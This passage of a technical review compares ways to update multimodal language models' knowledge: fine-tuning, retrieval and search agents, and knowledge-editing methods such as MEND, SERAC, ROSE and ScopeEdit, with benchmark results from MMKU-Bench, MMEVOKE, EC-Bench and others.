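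Even the 38.4% may be an overestimate. The fine-tuned Qwen scored 11.8 on changed facts by F1, which also penalizes extra words, compared with 67.4 when it had the right text. Its answers evidently contained many extra words, and a long answer is more likely to include the reference answer by luck.

The researchers think changed facts were easier to learn than unknown ones because the models could build on what they already knew about the subject. But the two sets cover different subjects, which may also have affected the results. On multiple-choice questions, where the old answer was one of the options, the models generally did better on unknown facts.

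The changed facts also differ from real updates because a language model made them up. A footballer's move to another club fits with what a model has learned about football, and some reports of it may already be in the training data. The claim that a Canadian animal now lives in Germany contradicts what the model has learned about the animal's range, climate and relatives. Training on thousands of such claims may do more harm than training on true news. The researchers acknowledge that invented changes may not be representative.

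### A repair for stale answers that increased hallucination

*MMKU-Bench* also tested what the models lost. POPE and HallusionBench, described earlier, measure hallucination, and MME is a broad test of perception and reasoning.

| Model and training | POPE | HallusionBench | MME |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL, original | 89.6 | 67.9 | 1,688 |
| Full fine-tuning, changed facts | 49.9 | 34.3 | 499 |
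| Full fine-tuning, unknown facts | 82.9 | 59.8 | 1,091 |
| LoRA, changed facts | 56.5 | 63.6 | 985 |
| LoRA, unknown facts | 86.6 | 63.7 | 1,515 |
| Qwen, original | 86.4 | 65.2 | 1,692 |
| Full fine-tuning, changed facts | 61.8 | 16.9 | 394 |
| Full fine-tuning, unknown facts | 75.6 | 28.2 | 1,163 |
| LoRA, changed facts | 81.8 | 26.7 | 1,154 |
| LoRA, unknown facts | 80.5 | 36.2 | 1,505 |

Full fine-tuning on changed facts corrected about a third of InternVL's answers but roughly halved its HallusionBench score. Training on unknown facts did less damage than training on changed ones, which would make sense if the harm comes partly from contradicting what the model has already learned. LoRA usually did less damage than full fine-tuning, but on MMBench, a multiple-choice test, Qwen fell from 82.2 to 30.3 after full fine-tuning on changed facts and to 9.1 after LoRA.

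Some of the lost points may reflect a failure to follow instructions rather than worse perception. *When Large Multimodal Models Confront Evolving Knowledge* (Jiang, Du and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from another fine-tuned model. Asked to say in a single word or phrase whether a picture showed C++ code, the original model answered "Yes". The fine-tuned model ignored the instruction and made up a story about a program by Bjarne Stroustrup running on a 1950s UNIVAC computer.

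Editing methods largely preserved general abilities but corrected few facts. WISE, for example, left most general scores almost unchanged but updated only about 6% of the facts that had changed.

### Facts learned from pictures and facts learned from words

*MMKU-Bench* also trained models on one kind of question and tested them on the other. The table shows the results of full fine-tuning.

| Trained with | Tested with | Qwen, changed | Qwen, unknown | InternVL, changed | InternVL, unknown |
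|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures | Pictures | 38.4% | 18.2% | 35.2% | 17.4% |
| Pictures | Names | 19.9% | 13.6% | 19.8% | 13.7% |
| Names | Pictures | 32.2% | 14.7% | 27.6% | 11.7% |

For changed facts, training with names carried over to pictures better than training with pictures carried over to names. The form of the examples may explain this. The picture examples only call a water lily "this flower", so the model has to supply the name itself before it can connect the new fact to that name. The text examples state the name, so the model only has to recognize the flower when it later sees a picture, which it could already do.

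That explanation does not work for unknown people. A model that has learned about a new actor only in words cannot connect the actor's face with the name, so some of the correct answers in the last row were probably guesses from the question or from other details in the picture.

### How retrieval finds a text

*MMKU-Bench* gave the models the right text, so it did not test whether a system could find it. A typical system looks for it like this:

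1. Before any question arrives, an encoder turns each stored document, with its picture if it has one, into a vector d.
2. When a user sends a photograph and a question, the encoder turns one or both of them into a vector v.
3. The system ranks the documents by cosine similarity, (v · d) / (‖v‖ ‖d‖), and picks the closest few.
4. It adds their text to the prompt, and the model answers from the photograph, the question and the text together.

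Jiang and colleagues compared this with fine-tuning on MMEVOKE, their benchmark from May 2025. Its 9,422 items are 4,928 CNN news stories and 4,494 new Wikipedia entities, all from 2024 or later. Unlike the changed facts in *MMKU-Bench*, these facts are real. The researchers used two models from 2023, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL-Chat, so that nearly all the facts would be new to the models.

| Method | LLaVA, all | LLaVA, news | LLaVA, entities | Qwen-VL-Chat, all |
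|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 4.9% | 7.4% | 2.2% | 5.8% |
| LoRA | 15.2% | 17.7% | 12.5% | 7.0% |
| Full fine-tuning | 18.0% | 21.4% | 14.4% | 10.2% |
| Retrieval by text | 24.1% | 37.3% | 9.5% | 21.8% |
| Retrieval by image | 25.3% | 19.3% | 31.8% | 22.3% |
| Retrieval by both | 40.7% | 40.1% | 41.3% | 32.8% |
| Sufficient text supplied | 56.1% | 56.8% | 55.4% | 49.0% |

Retrieval by text worked fairly well for news, probably because the questions often describe the event. It did badly on entities, probably because a question about "the car in the image" contains no name to look up.

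Newer models made better use of the text. GPT-4.1 scored 75.0% when it had sufficient text but 39.6% when it had to search the web itself, a drop of about 35 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 72.2% to 44.2%. The search service Perplexity had the best web search score, 48.3%.

### Learning more and forgetting less

Fine-tuning worked better when Jiang and colleagues gave the model more varied examples of each fact, and worse when they mechanically altered existing examples. Adding one description that restated the fact in a new way raised accuracy by 11%, and adding one real photograph of an entity raised it by 43%, though these are relative gains on low scores. Replacing words with synonyms lowered accuracy by 6%, and altering the existing photograph, for example by rotating it, lowered it by 47%.

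The researchers then tried to stop LLaVA from losing its earlier abilities. The table shows the average relative loss over 12 tests and three of the scores. MIA-Bench tests whether a model follows instructions.

| Training | Average loss | MIA-Bench | POPE | HallusionBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 66.3 | 86.9 | 21.8 |
| Full fine-tuning | 25.9% | 25.3 | 74.2 | 9.3 |
| LoRA | 25.7% | 29.7 | 74.0 | 8.8 |
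| Full fine-tuning with replay | 9.1% | 51.2 | 86.5 | 16.2 |
| LoRA with replay | 6.8% | 62.3 | 85.4 | 17.9 |
| MoELoRA | 8.3% | 65.0 | 83.9 | 18.5 |
| EWC | 23.0% | 29.8 | 76.2 | 10.8 |
| LwF | 23.2% | 36.2 | 79.2 | 9.1 |

Replay helped here, too: mixing in old training data equal to 10% of the new data removed most of the loss. MoELoRA trains several small LoRA modules, or *experts*, and a router that sets how much each contributes. This keeps some of the new learning separate from the old. MoELoRA worked nearly as well as replay overall, but its score for reading text in images fell from 30.8 to 20.1, a larger drop than with plain LoRA.

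The other two methods, EWC and LwF, did not help much. EWC penalizes changes to weights that seem important for earlier tasks, and LwF penalizes changes to the model's outputs. The LwF result is surprising because Kaplan and colleagues succeeded with self-distillation, which comes from LwF. But they worked with text models, measured only familiar facts in their main experiment, and first trained the copy to answer in the right format. Those differences may matter, so their success does not yet show that self-distillation would protect a multimodal model's other abilities.

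### Searching with the picture

Since the MMEVOKE tests, developers have built *search agents*, models that decide what to look up. The simplest pattern, used in *Securing the Floor and Raising the Ceiling* (2026), has two steps. The model first gets image search results and picks out the relevant face, object or place. It then decides whether it also needs a text search. For the Messi photograph, the image search should supply his name and the text search his club.

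More elaborate agents repeat such steps. The agent in *MTA-Agent* (2026) works in up to six rounds. In each round it reasons about what it has found, chooses one of seven tools and adds the result to its notes. The tools include web search, reading the text in an image, and *reverse image search*, which finds images similar to a given one.

In *Beyond Entity Recognition*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how well these searches work using their benchmark, VC-VQA, which has 30,000 questions of three kinds. The first describes somebody in a picture and asks for a fact about them. The second gives a fact, such as a date of birth, and asks about the appearance of the person it fits. The third asks how something looks in a different picture, which the agent has to find. The table shows the results for Qwen3.6-27B, an open model from 2026.

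| Help | Fact about a pictured person | Person who fits a fact | Look in another picture | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.8% | 44.6% | 53.2% | 46.5% |
| Names supplied | 76.5% | 84.6% | 53.8% | 71.6% |
| Right evidence supplied | 89.6% | 89.0% | 81.6% | 86.7% |
| Web search, all tools | 50.7% | 51.5% | 62.2% | 54.8% |
| Without reverse image search | 43.8% | 45.7% | 56.4% | 48.7% |
| Without searching for images by words | 51.3% | 50.1% | 30.8% | 44.1% |

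Supplying the right evidence raised accuracy by 40 points, but the agent's own search raised it by only 8. For questions about people, supplying the names helped far more than web access. The agent evidently often failed to identify who was in the picture, which can misdirect every later search. Most of the benefit from searching came from reverse image search, and without it, web search raised accuracy by about 2 points.

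Search can also make answers worse. When the agent could not search for images using text, its accuracy on questions about how things look elsewhere fell to 30.8%, compared with 53.2% without any search.

Knowledge stored in a model's weights still matters when the model can search. In a separate test with a fixed library of Wikipedia pages, GPT-4o's score rose from 27.3% without search to 49.6% with it, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from 57.1% to 61.9%. Search closed more than half of the gap between them, but Gemini stayed ahead. Qwen3.6-27B planned the searches for both, so Gemini might have done better by planning its own.

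Search also helps with harder tasks, but agents still fail most of them. *VisSearch-Bench* (Wu, Nie and colleagues, 2026) contains 204 tasks that require an agent to connect several images and facts. GPT-5.5 solved 6.4% of them without tools and 25.5% with search. The best system, which used Kimi K3, solved 26.5%. On tasks that involve distinguishing things that look alike, no model solved any without tools, while the two best agents solved 44.1%. Search can therefore correct some recognition failures by letting an agent compare the photograph with labelled pictures of each candidate. These tasks are much harder than ordinary questions, so the low totals do not show how often search fails in everyday use.

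### Wrong sources

Even a good query can retrieve the wrong text. *CC-VQA* (2026) warns that retrieval by similarity may return inaccurate passages that conflict with what a model has correctly learned and mislead it. For example, a search might return text about a church that looks like the one pictured but had a different architect. The passages are also long. They averaged 107 sentences in a sample from InfoSeek, a benchmark of factual questions about pictures, and a question may need only one of those sentences.

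Choosing searches step by step reduces this problem. In the Wikipedia test, Ma and colleagues also tried a simpler system that always fetched the most similar picture and its accompanying text. It raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score by only 0.3 points, compared with 4.8 for the agent.

Search also returns errors that are already online. A later search for the photograph of Mariam Dawwas, for example, could have found both AFP's caption and posts repeating Grok's false answer, and an agent would have had to judge which to trust.

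### Models that keep to their old answer

A model can have the right document in its prompt and still answer from memory. In *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026) found that this often depends on whether the question shows its subject in an image or names it in text. They gave seven open models a short text that contradicted a fact the model had learned, such as who painted a picture. They kept only cases where the model could recognize the subject and had answered correctly without the text.

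Qwen2.5-VL-7B kept its original answer about the artist 4.0% of the time when the question named the artwork and 52.2% of the time when the question showed a picture of it. For Ministral 3 14B, the figures were 37.4% and 84.7%. The gap appeared in every model except Gemma 3 27B, out of seven tested. For birth years, however, all seven models nearly always followed the text, whether the question used a name or a picture.

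The texts in this experiment were false, so a model that ignored them was right. But it would also wrongly ignore a true report of a recent change, and this is more likely when the user sends a photograph.

The researchers traced the difference to the early layers that normally supply stored facts. When a name appears in the question, attention to the contradictory text weakens those layers' contribution, and blocking this attention made the models return to their old answers. When a picture replaced the name, blocking this attention changed little. The researchers think the model identifies the pictured person or thing too late for the text to suppress the stored fact.

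This is hard to reconcile with the results of Venhoff and colleagues, who found that Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which are also in this study, identify pictures in their early layers. However, their probes distinguished general categories, and the models may identify a particular building or painting only in later layers.

Step-by-step reasoning barely reduced the gap, although it does help models recall facts from pictures. Adding more visual information to the context did reduce the gap, so a retrieval system might do better if it supplied the article's photographs along with its text.

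The form of the document can matter too. Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, gave 13 models passages that contradicted what they had learned, either as text or as an image of the same text. They compared how often a model followed each version:

G = 100 · (image rate − text rate) / (image rate + text rate)

On one set of questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the image 2.5 times as often as the text (a G of 42.9), and GPT-5.4 followed it about 1.4 times as often (a G of 15.3). Most of the open models showed little preference, and the older LLaVA models preferred text. When a text and an image gave different new answers, reversing their order changed which one 8 of the 13 models favoured. A company could therefore change how often its chatbot accepts a correction by supplying web pages as screenshots instead of text.

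### Delay, and training a model to search

Fine-tuning takes time once, while search adds time to every question. The agent in *Visual-Seeker* (2026) can use up to 15 rounds, and Wu and colleagues allowed up to 30 rounds and 60 tool calls. If each round takes five seconds, 15 rounds take 75 seconds. The agents that made more tool calls were not always more accurate. For a simple question about a well-known person, one image search and one text search may be enough.

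Even when a model can search, changing its weights is still useful, mainly for teaching it how to search. That skill does not go out of date when a fact changes, such as which club a footballer plays for. *Visual-Seeker* fine-tunes a model on examples of successful searches to teach it which tool to use and when. *ModalSearcher* (2026) also trains a model to search. Its 8-billion-parameter model scored 21.9 points higher than Qwen3-VL-8B, a model of the same size, on questions that require searching.

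## Can single facts be corrected by editing the model?

Knowledge editing changes one answer at a time, which aims to avoid the damage fine-tuning can do and the delay searching adds. A single edit usually produces the new answer. However, edited models often can't use the new fact to answer related questions, and most methods get worse as edits accumulate.

### What an edit has to achieve

Suppose a model with weights θ sees a photograph v of Messi and the question p, "Which club does this person play for?", and answers "Paris Saint-Germain". An edit supplies the new answer o*, "Inter Miami". Song and colleagues give three standard criteria for the edited weights θ′:

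- *Reliability*: the model gives the new answer to the same picture and question, so f(v, p; θ′) = o*.
- *Generality*: it also gives the new answer when the question has different wording or the picture is another one of Messi, so f(v′, p′; θ′) = o*.
- *Locality*: it gives the same answers as before to unrelated pictures and questions, so f(v″, p″; θ′) = f(v″, p″; θ).

A model that answered "Inter Miami" to everything would meet the first two criteria but fail the third, locality. Locality compares the edited model with the original, not with the truth, so if the original named the wrong club for another player, a perfectly local edit would keep that mistake.

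### Four ways to edit

*Layer tuning* is ordinary fine-tuning on a single example, with nearly all the weights frozen. It has no step to keep the model's other answers from changing. Wu and colleagues made ten small updates to the last layer of LLaVA-1.5's backbone.

*MEND* uses a second network, the editor, to calculate the change. Developers first train the editor on practice edits, 5,000 of them in the tests by Wu and colleagues. This training rewards the new answer and penalizes changes to unrelated ones. A real edit then takes three steps:

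1. The program calculates the *gradient*, which shows how each weight should move to make the new answer more likely.
2. The editor converts the gradient into a change that should do less damage elsewhere.
3. The program adds this change to a few layers of the model.

For a single token, the gradient of a weight matrix is the product of two vectors, δuᵀ, so the editor can work with those vectors instead of the full matrix. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, that means 8,192 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

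*SERAC* leaves the model's weights unchanged and stores each edit in a separate memory. For each question, a classifier predicts whether a stored edit applies. If one does, a second, smaller model answers using that edit; otherwise the original model answers. If the classifier wrongly matches a photograph of Mac Allister to the edit about Messi, the user gets the wrong club even though the original model has not changed.

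*IKE* puts the new fact in the prompt, along with examples of similar edits that show when to apply a new fact and when to ignore it. The correction lasts only while it is in the prompt, so IKE is close to retrieval.

### Benchmarks for editing

Cheng, Tian and colleagues introduced MMEdit, the first benchmark for editing multimodal models, in 2023. It tests edits to image captions and to answers about images. VLKEB (2024) uses real-world images and adds a test of *portability*, whether the model can use an edited fact to answer a related question. MMKE-Bench (2025) covers more varied visual knowledge.

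Portability is much harder to achieve than reliability. In *Multimodal Knowledge Edit-Scoped Generalization for Online Recursive MLLM Editing*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested single edits to LLaVA-1.5 on VLKEB. Layer tuning scored 99.9 for reliability but 30.7 for portability.

Locality scores depend heavily on the test set-up. For layer tuning of LLaVA-1.5 on VLKEB questions, locality on pictures after one edit is 91.4 in the results Song and colleagues reproduce, 30.4 in those of Li and colleagues and 24.3 in those of Wu and colleagues. SERAC scores low in all three, from 1.9 to 14.2. Comparisons between methods are therefore safest within a single study.

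### Single edits and accumulated edits

Jiang and colleagues tested editing on MINED, their benchmark of facts that change over time. They took questions that LLaVA-1.5 had not answered fully correctly and edited in the right answers. In one test they restored the original weights after each edit, and in another they made all the edits to the same model before testing every fact. The scores combine reliability and generality because they average over rewordings of the question and different pictures.

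| Method | All tasks, single edits | All tasks, accumulated | "Currently", single edits | "Currently", accumulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning the language layers | 97.2 | 54.0 | 98.0 | 31.0 |
| Tuning the visual side | 86.6 | 34.8 | 85.8 | 12.6 |
| SERAC | 61.6 | 51.2 | 66.1 | 53.7 |

Tuning the language layers worked best for single edits, but its score fell by 43 points when edits accumulated. SERAC lost only 10 points, probably because a new entry in its memory does not overwrite earlier ones. IKE scored 76.0 and MEND 62.7 on single edits, but the test of accumulated edits did not include them.

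The average of 54.0 also overstates layer tuning's performance. Layer tuning scored 99 to 100 on two tasks where the right response is to decline and on one with yes-or-no answers. Many edits in those tasks teach the same few responses, so later edits may reinforce earlier ones. On the other six tasks, layer tuning averaged 31.1 and SERAC 47.9. SERAC was therefore clearly better for facts such as players' current clubs once edits had accumulated.

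### A picture of Biden relabelled as Trump

MINED's edits change a fact about someone the model can usually recognize. Wu and colleagues studied edits that change how the model identifies the subject of a picture. In their main example, a model recognizes Joe Biden in a picture, and an edit relabels the picture as Donald Trump. The edited model answers "Trump" when asked who is in the picture, but it may also answer "Trump" when asked in text alone, "What is the full name of Biden?" The researchers call this *entity identity confusion*.

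The edit should break the link between the picture and Biden, create one between the picture and Trump, and keep the two men separate. Asking the model who is in the picture can't test all three. The model may answer "Trump" because the picture is now linked to Trump, or because the picture is still linked to Biden and the edit has attached the name "Trump" to him.

EC-Bench, which Wu and colleagues built from 1,545 VLKEB edits and published in May 2026, has a separate test for each link. In one edit, a still from the film *The Full Monty* gets the label *Hustle & Flow*. The tests are:

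- **Confusion:** The model has to name the film *The Full Monty* without seeing a picture. The answer "Hustle & Flow" counts as confusion.
- **Old binding:** The model sees the still and chooses whether the film is about unemployed steelworkers or aspiring rappers. Choosing the steelworkers suggests that it still links the still to *The Full Monty*.
- **New binding:** The model sees the still and has to name the film's distributor. The right answer is now the distributor of *Hustle & Flow*.

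The table shows results for LLaVA-1.5. KE is an older method that, like MEND, trains a network to calculate weight changes. Lower scores are better for confusion and the old binding, and higher scores are better in the other columns.

| Edit | Success | Confusion | Old binding | New binding | Other pictures unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.4 | 26.1 | 92.2 | 40.4 | 100.0 |
| Tuning the last language layer | 99.4 | 99.1 | 72.3 | 33.7 | 24.3 |
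| Tuning an early language layer | 99.5 | 45.1 | 68.8 | 53.4 | 38.7 |
| Tuning the projector | 99.9 | 26.1 | 51.2 | 54.6 | 18.8 |
| MEND, last layers | 99.0 | 97.2 | 92.1 | 38.8 | 86.8 |
| MEND, middle layers | 98.6 | 59.7 | 92.6 | 43.9 | 97.2 |
| KE | 99.2 | 96.1 | 92.7 | 38.1 | 16.3 |
| SERAC | 99.6 | 75.4 | 92.2 | 48.1 | 2.0 |
| IKE | 100.0 | 66.9 | 45.4 | 63.2 | 14.4 |

These scores measure how many tokens of the expected answer the model predicts when given the correct preceding tokens, so they are not exact shares of cases. A model that has never confused the two films might still predict "& Flow" after "Hustle", which helps explain why the unedited model scores 26.1 for confusion.

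Every method has a nearly perfect success score, but tuning the last language layer also raised the confusion score from 26.1 to 99.1 and left the model slightly worse at answering questions about the new subject than before the edit. MEND, KE and SERAC hardly changed the old-binding score. Wu and colleagues conclude that the edited model still recognizes Biden and then follows a false link from Biden to the name "Trump".

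The old-binding scores need some caution because the old subject's answer is always option A, so a model that tends to choose A gets a high score regardless of what it recognizes. This matters less when comparing the same model before and after an edit.

The confusion might also come from the question's wording. The text-only question is nearly the same as the one used for the edit, but with a name in place of the picture. Fang and colleagues found that fine-tuning could tie a new answer to the wording of a question, so the edited model might answer "Trump" when asked for anyone's full name. A matching question about a third person, such as Barack Obama, would distinguish this from a specific link between Biden and Trump, but EC-Bench does not have one.

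The benchmark's results may not hold for newer or larger models, because all four models tested date from 2023 and have only about 7 or 8 billion parameters. The edits also give pictures false labels. Correcting a real misidentification may be easier, because the details in the picture would support the new name.

### Why edits to the visual side cause less confusion

Tuning the projector left the confusion score at 26.1, the same as before the edit. A text-only question never passes through the projector, so changing the projector can't affect the answer. The score would be the same even if the edit had ruined the model's ability to recognize pictures.

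The old-binding and new-binding scores are better evidence that visual edits can work. Tuning the projector lowered the old-binding score from 92.2 to 51.2, about what guessing between two options would give, and raised the new-binding score from 40.4 to 54.6. But it preserved only 18.8% of the model's output on other pictures, and tuning part of Qwen-VL's vision encoder preserved only 4.0%. Editing the visual side therefore protects answers to text questions but can badly damage answers about other pictures. It was also the worst of the three methods in MINED's accumulated test.

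Wu and colleagues propose editing the early layers of the backbone, before the model has fully identified what the picture shows. When they tuned LLaVA-1.5 at different depths, confusion rose slowly with depth across the first few layers and then steeply from the middle onwards. This fits Venhoff and colleagues' finding that LLaVA models identify a picture's subject in their middle layers. An edit before that point can affect recognition, while a later one mostly changes how the model uses an identity it has already formed.

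Tuning an early layer instead of the last one reduced confusion but did not fully replace the old identity. On LLaVA-1.5, confusion fell from 99.1 to 45.1, but the old-binding score fell only from 72.3 to 68.8. On MiniGPT-4, confusion fell from 69.7 to 42.3, but success also fell, from 100.0 to 82.2, and the old-binding score rose from 51.0 to 76.2.

### Questions that build on an edited fact

An edit is more useful if the model can reason from it. In *Hybrid-DMKG*, Yuan, Huang and colleagues tested whether models can do this with MMQAKE, a benchmark of 1,278 edits and questions that take two to five steps. One edit relabels a picture of the musician Roy Bittan as Gustavo Santaolalla. When asked for the capital of the country where the person in the picture was born, the model should answer Buenos Aires instead of Washington.

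LLaVA answered 0.7% of these questions correctly after editing with MEND, 6.6% with SERAC and 38.9% with IKE. The IKE score fell to 16.4% when every intermediate step also had to be right, so the model often reached the right final answer through wrong or incomplete steps.

The researchers' own system did best in this comparison, with 53.8% of final answers correct and 29.9% correct at every step. It uses retrieval and leaves the model's weights unchanged. It stores the facts and pictures in an outside database, splits each question into steps and looks up what each step needs.

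### Long series of edits

A working system would need many corrections over its lifetime, and MEND is unsuited to this. In the VLKEB results that Song and colleagues reproduce, its reliability on LLaVA-1.5 fell from 92.1 after one edit to 0.6 after 100 and 0.03 after 1,000. Li and colleagues found that successive MEND edits increasingly changed the same weights in the same direction, so new edits interfered with earlier ones. The model's internal vectors for unrelated questions also drifted from their original values.

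*ROSE*, the November 2026 method by Song and colleagues, tries to prevent this interference. It copies one weight matrix in a late layer and edits only the copy. Suppose the copy is W and an earlier edit used the input vector x. A later change ΔW preserves the earlier result if ΔW · x = 0, because then

(W + ΔW)x = Wx + ΔW · x = Wx

To achieve this, *ROSE* keeps a matrix Q whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors covering the directions of all the earlier inputs. It then removes those directions from each new gradient g:

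g′ = g − gQQᵀ

For any earlier input x in those directions, QQᵀx = x, so g′x = gx − gx = 0. In practice the protection is approximate, because *ROSE* keeps only one summary vector for each picture and one for each question. *ROSE* also limits each update to the half of the copy's weights that editing has changed most.

*ROSE* compares each new question and its picture with those of the stored edits. It uses the edited copy of the matrix only if they are similar enough, and the original otherwise. The table shows results for LLaVA-1.5 on VLKEB. LiveEdit, an earlier method, adds a small module for each edit and chooses among the modules when a question is asked.

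| Number of edits | Layer tuning, reliability | LiveEdit, reliability | *ROSE*, reliability | *ROSE*, other pictures of the same thing | *ROSE*, unrelated pictures unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.3 | 96.4 | 100.0 | 88.9 | 98.7 |
| 100 | 75.4 | 94.6 | 98.2 | 93.8 | 95.3 |
| 1,000 | 68.1 | 92.2 | 95.2 | 84.5 | 88.4 |

After 1,000 edits, *ROSE* was more reliable than LiveEdit, but LiveEdit preserved all the answers about unrelated pictures. Song and colleagues found that removing the perpendicular updates from *ROSE* lowered reliability from 95.2 to 78.7, and removing the similarity check lowered locality on pictures from 88.4 to 26.0. Much of the protection for unrelated answers therefore comes from deciding when to use an edit, as SERAC also does, rather than from making the change to the weights harmless.

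*ROSE* also has a limit, because each edit can add two directions to Q, and once Q covers every possible direction, any further change to the matrix would affect earlier edits. The input vectors of this matrix in LLaVA-1.5 have 11,008 numbers, so Q could reach that point after about 5,500 edits. Song and colleagues suggest dropping some of the stored directions, which would weaken the protection of older edits.

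### Edits that spread too little or too far

In a July 2026 paper, Li and colleagues examined edits that had succeeded on the original question. They edited LLaVA-1.5 with M-ORE, an earlier method for long series of edits. Of the successful edits, 28.6% did not carry over well enough to rewordings or other pictures, 7.2% changed unrelated answers, and 2.0% had both problems. The remaining 62.2% worked as intended.

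Their own method, ScopeEdit, reduces changes in directions that earlier edits have used, instead of blocking them completely:

ΔW = −η · g · (I + C)⁻¹

Here g is the gradient, η sets the size of the step, I is the identity matrix and C is the sum of kkᵀ over the input vectors k of earlier edits. If those vectors have a total squared length of 9 along one direction and zero along the others, the formula divides a new change in that direction by 10 and leaves changes in the other directions at full size. The method is *recursive*, meaning it calculates each new inverse from the previous one. The hundredth edit therefore takes no longer than the first, about 0.93 seconds.

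ScopeEdit splits each change to the backbone into two parts. One part always applies and helps the model learn the correction. The other helps the correction carry over between pictures and text, and its strength depends on how well the picture and question agree:

γ = σ(β(cos(a, b) − τ)) · min(‖a‖, ‖b‖) / max(‖a‖, ‖b‖)

The vectors a and b represent the picture and the question, τ is a threshold, and β sets how sharply γ changes around that threshold. The value of γ is high only when the two vectors have similar directions and lengths.

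After 100 edits to LLaVA-1.5, ScopeEdit scored 86.4 for generality to other pictures on MMEdit's captions, and M-ORE scored 78.3. On the real-world images in VLKEB, their scores were almost equal, at 91.4 and 90.5. Both methods preserved only about half of the model's behaviour on unrelated pictures.

Li and colleagues also tested Qwen3-VL, which is much newer than the models in EC-Bench. After 100 caption edits, ScopeEdit scored 91.2 for reliability and 73.8 for generality to other pictures, while M-ORE scored 93.9 and 65.4. Getting an edit to carry over to other pictures is therefore still a problem in a newer model.

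*Beyond Binary Edits* (2026) tries to improve generality by altering the model's internal vectors for the picture and question during training. The alterations make the new answer as unlikely as possible, so the edit has to work in difficult cases. On BLIP-2, an older model, this raised generality for single edits with the WISE method from 84.8 to 94.0. But it did not make a long series of edits safe. After 100 edits, reliability was only 51.2, compared with 48.6 for WISE alone, and locality on pictures was 3.4.

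### Which errors editing suits

Editing is most useful for a wrong or outdated fact about someone the model already recognizes. If the model identifies Messi but gives his club as Boca Juniors or Paris Saint-Germain, only the link between Messi and his club has to change. Single edits in MINED worked well on facts of this kind. An outdated club may not need an edit if adding a date to the question gets the model to name the newer club. If he changes clubs again, the model will need another edit.

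Editing is much less suitable when the model mistakes a photograph of Messi for Mac Allister. An edit can make it output "Messi" for that photograph, but the results on EC-Bench suggest that it may still use facts about Mac Allister, or start calling Mac Allister "Messi" in text. Editing the parts of the model that process images makes the naming error in text less likely, but can interfere with how the model recognizes other people.

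When a model invents a crest, there is no single stored fact to replace. Li and colleagues give an example of an edit that changes an answer about a picture from "train" to "bicycle". Such an edit can correct the answer for that picture and perhaps for similar ones, but it does not teach the model to check what other pictures show.

If a model fails to use a correct document, editing the fact into its weights may produce the right answer without the document, but the model may still fail to use the next one. IKE is a poor remedy for this failure because it also depends on the model using text in the prompt.
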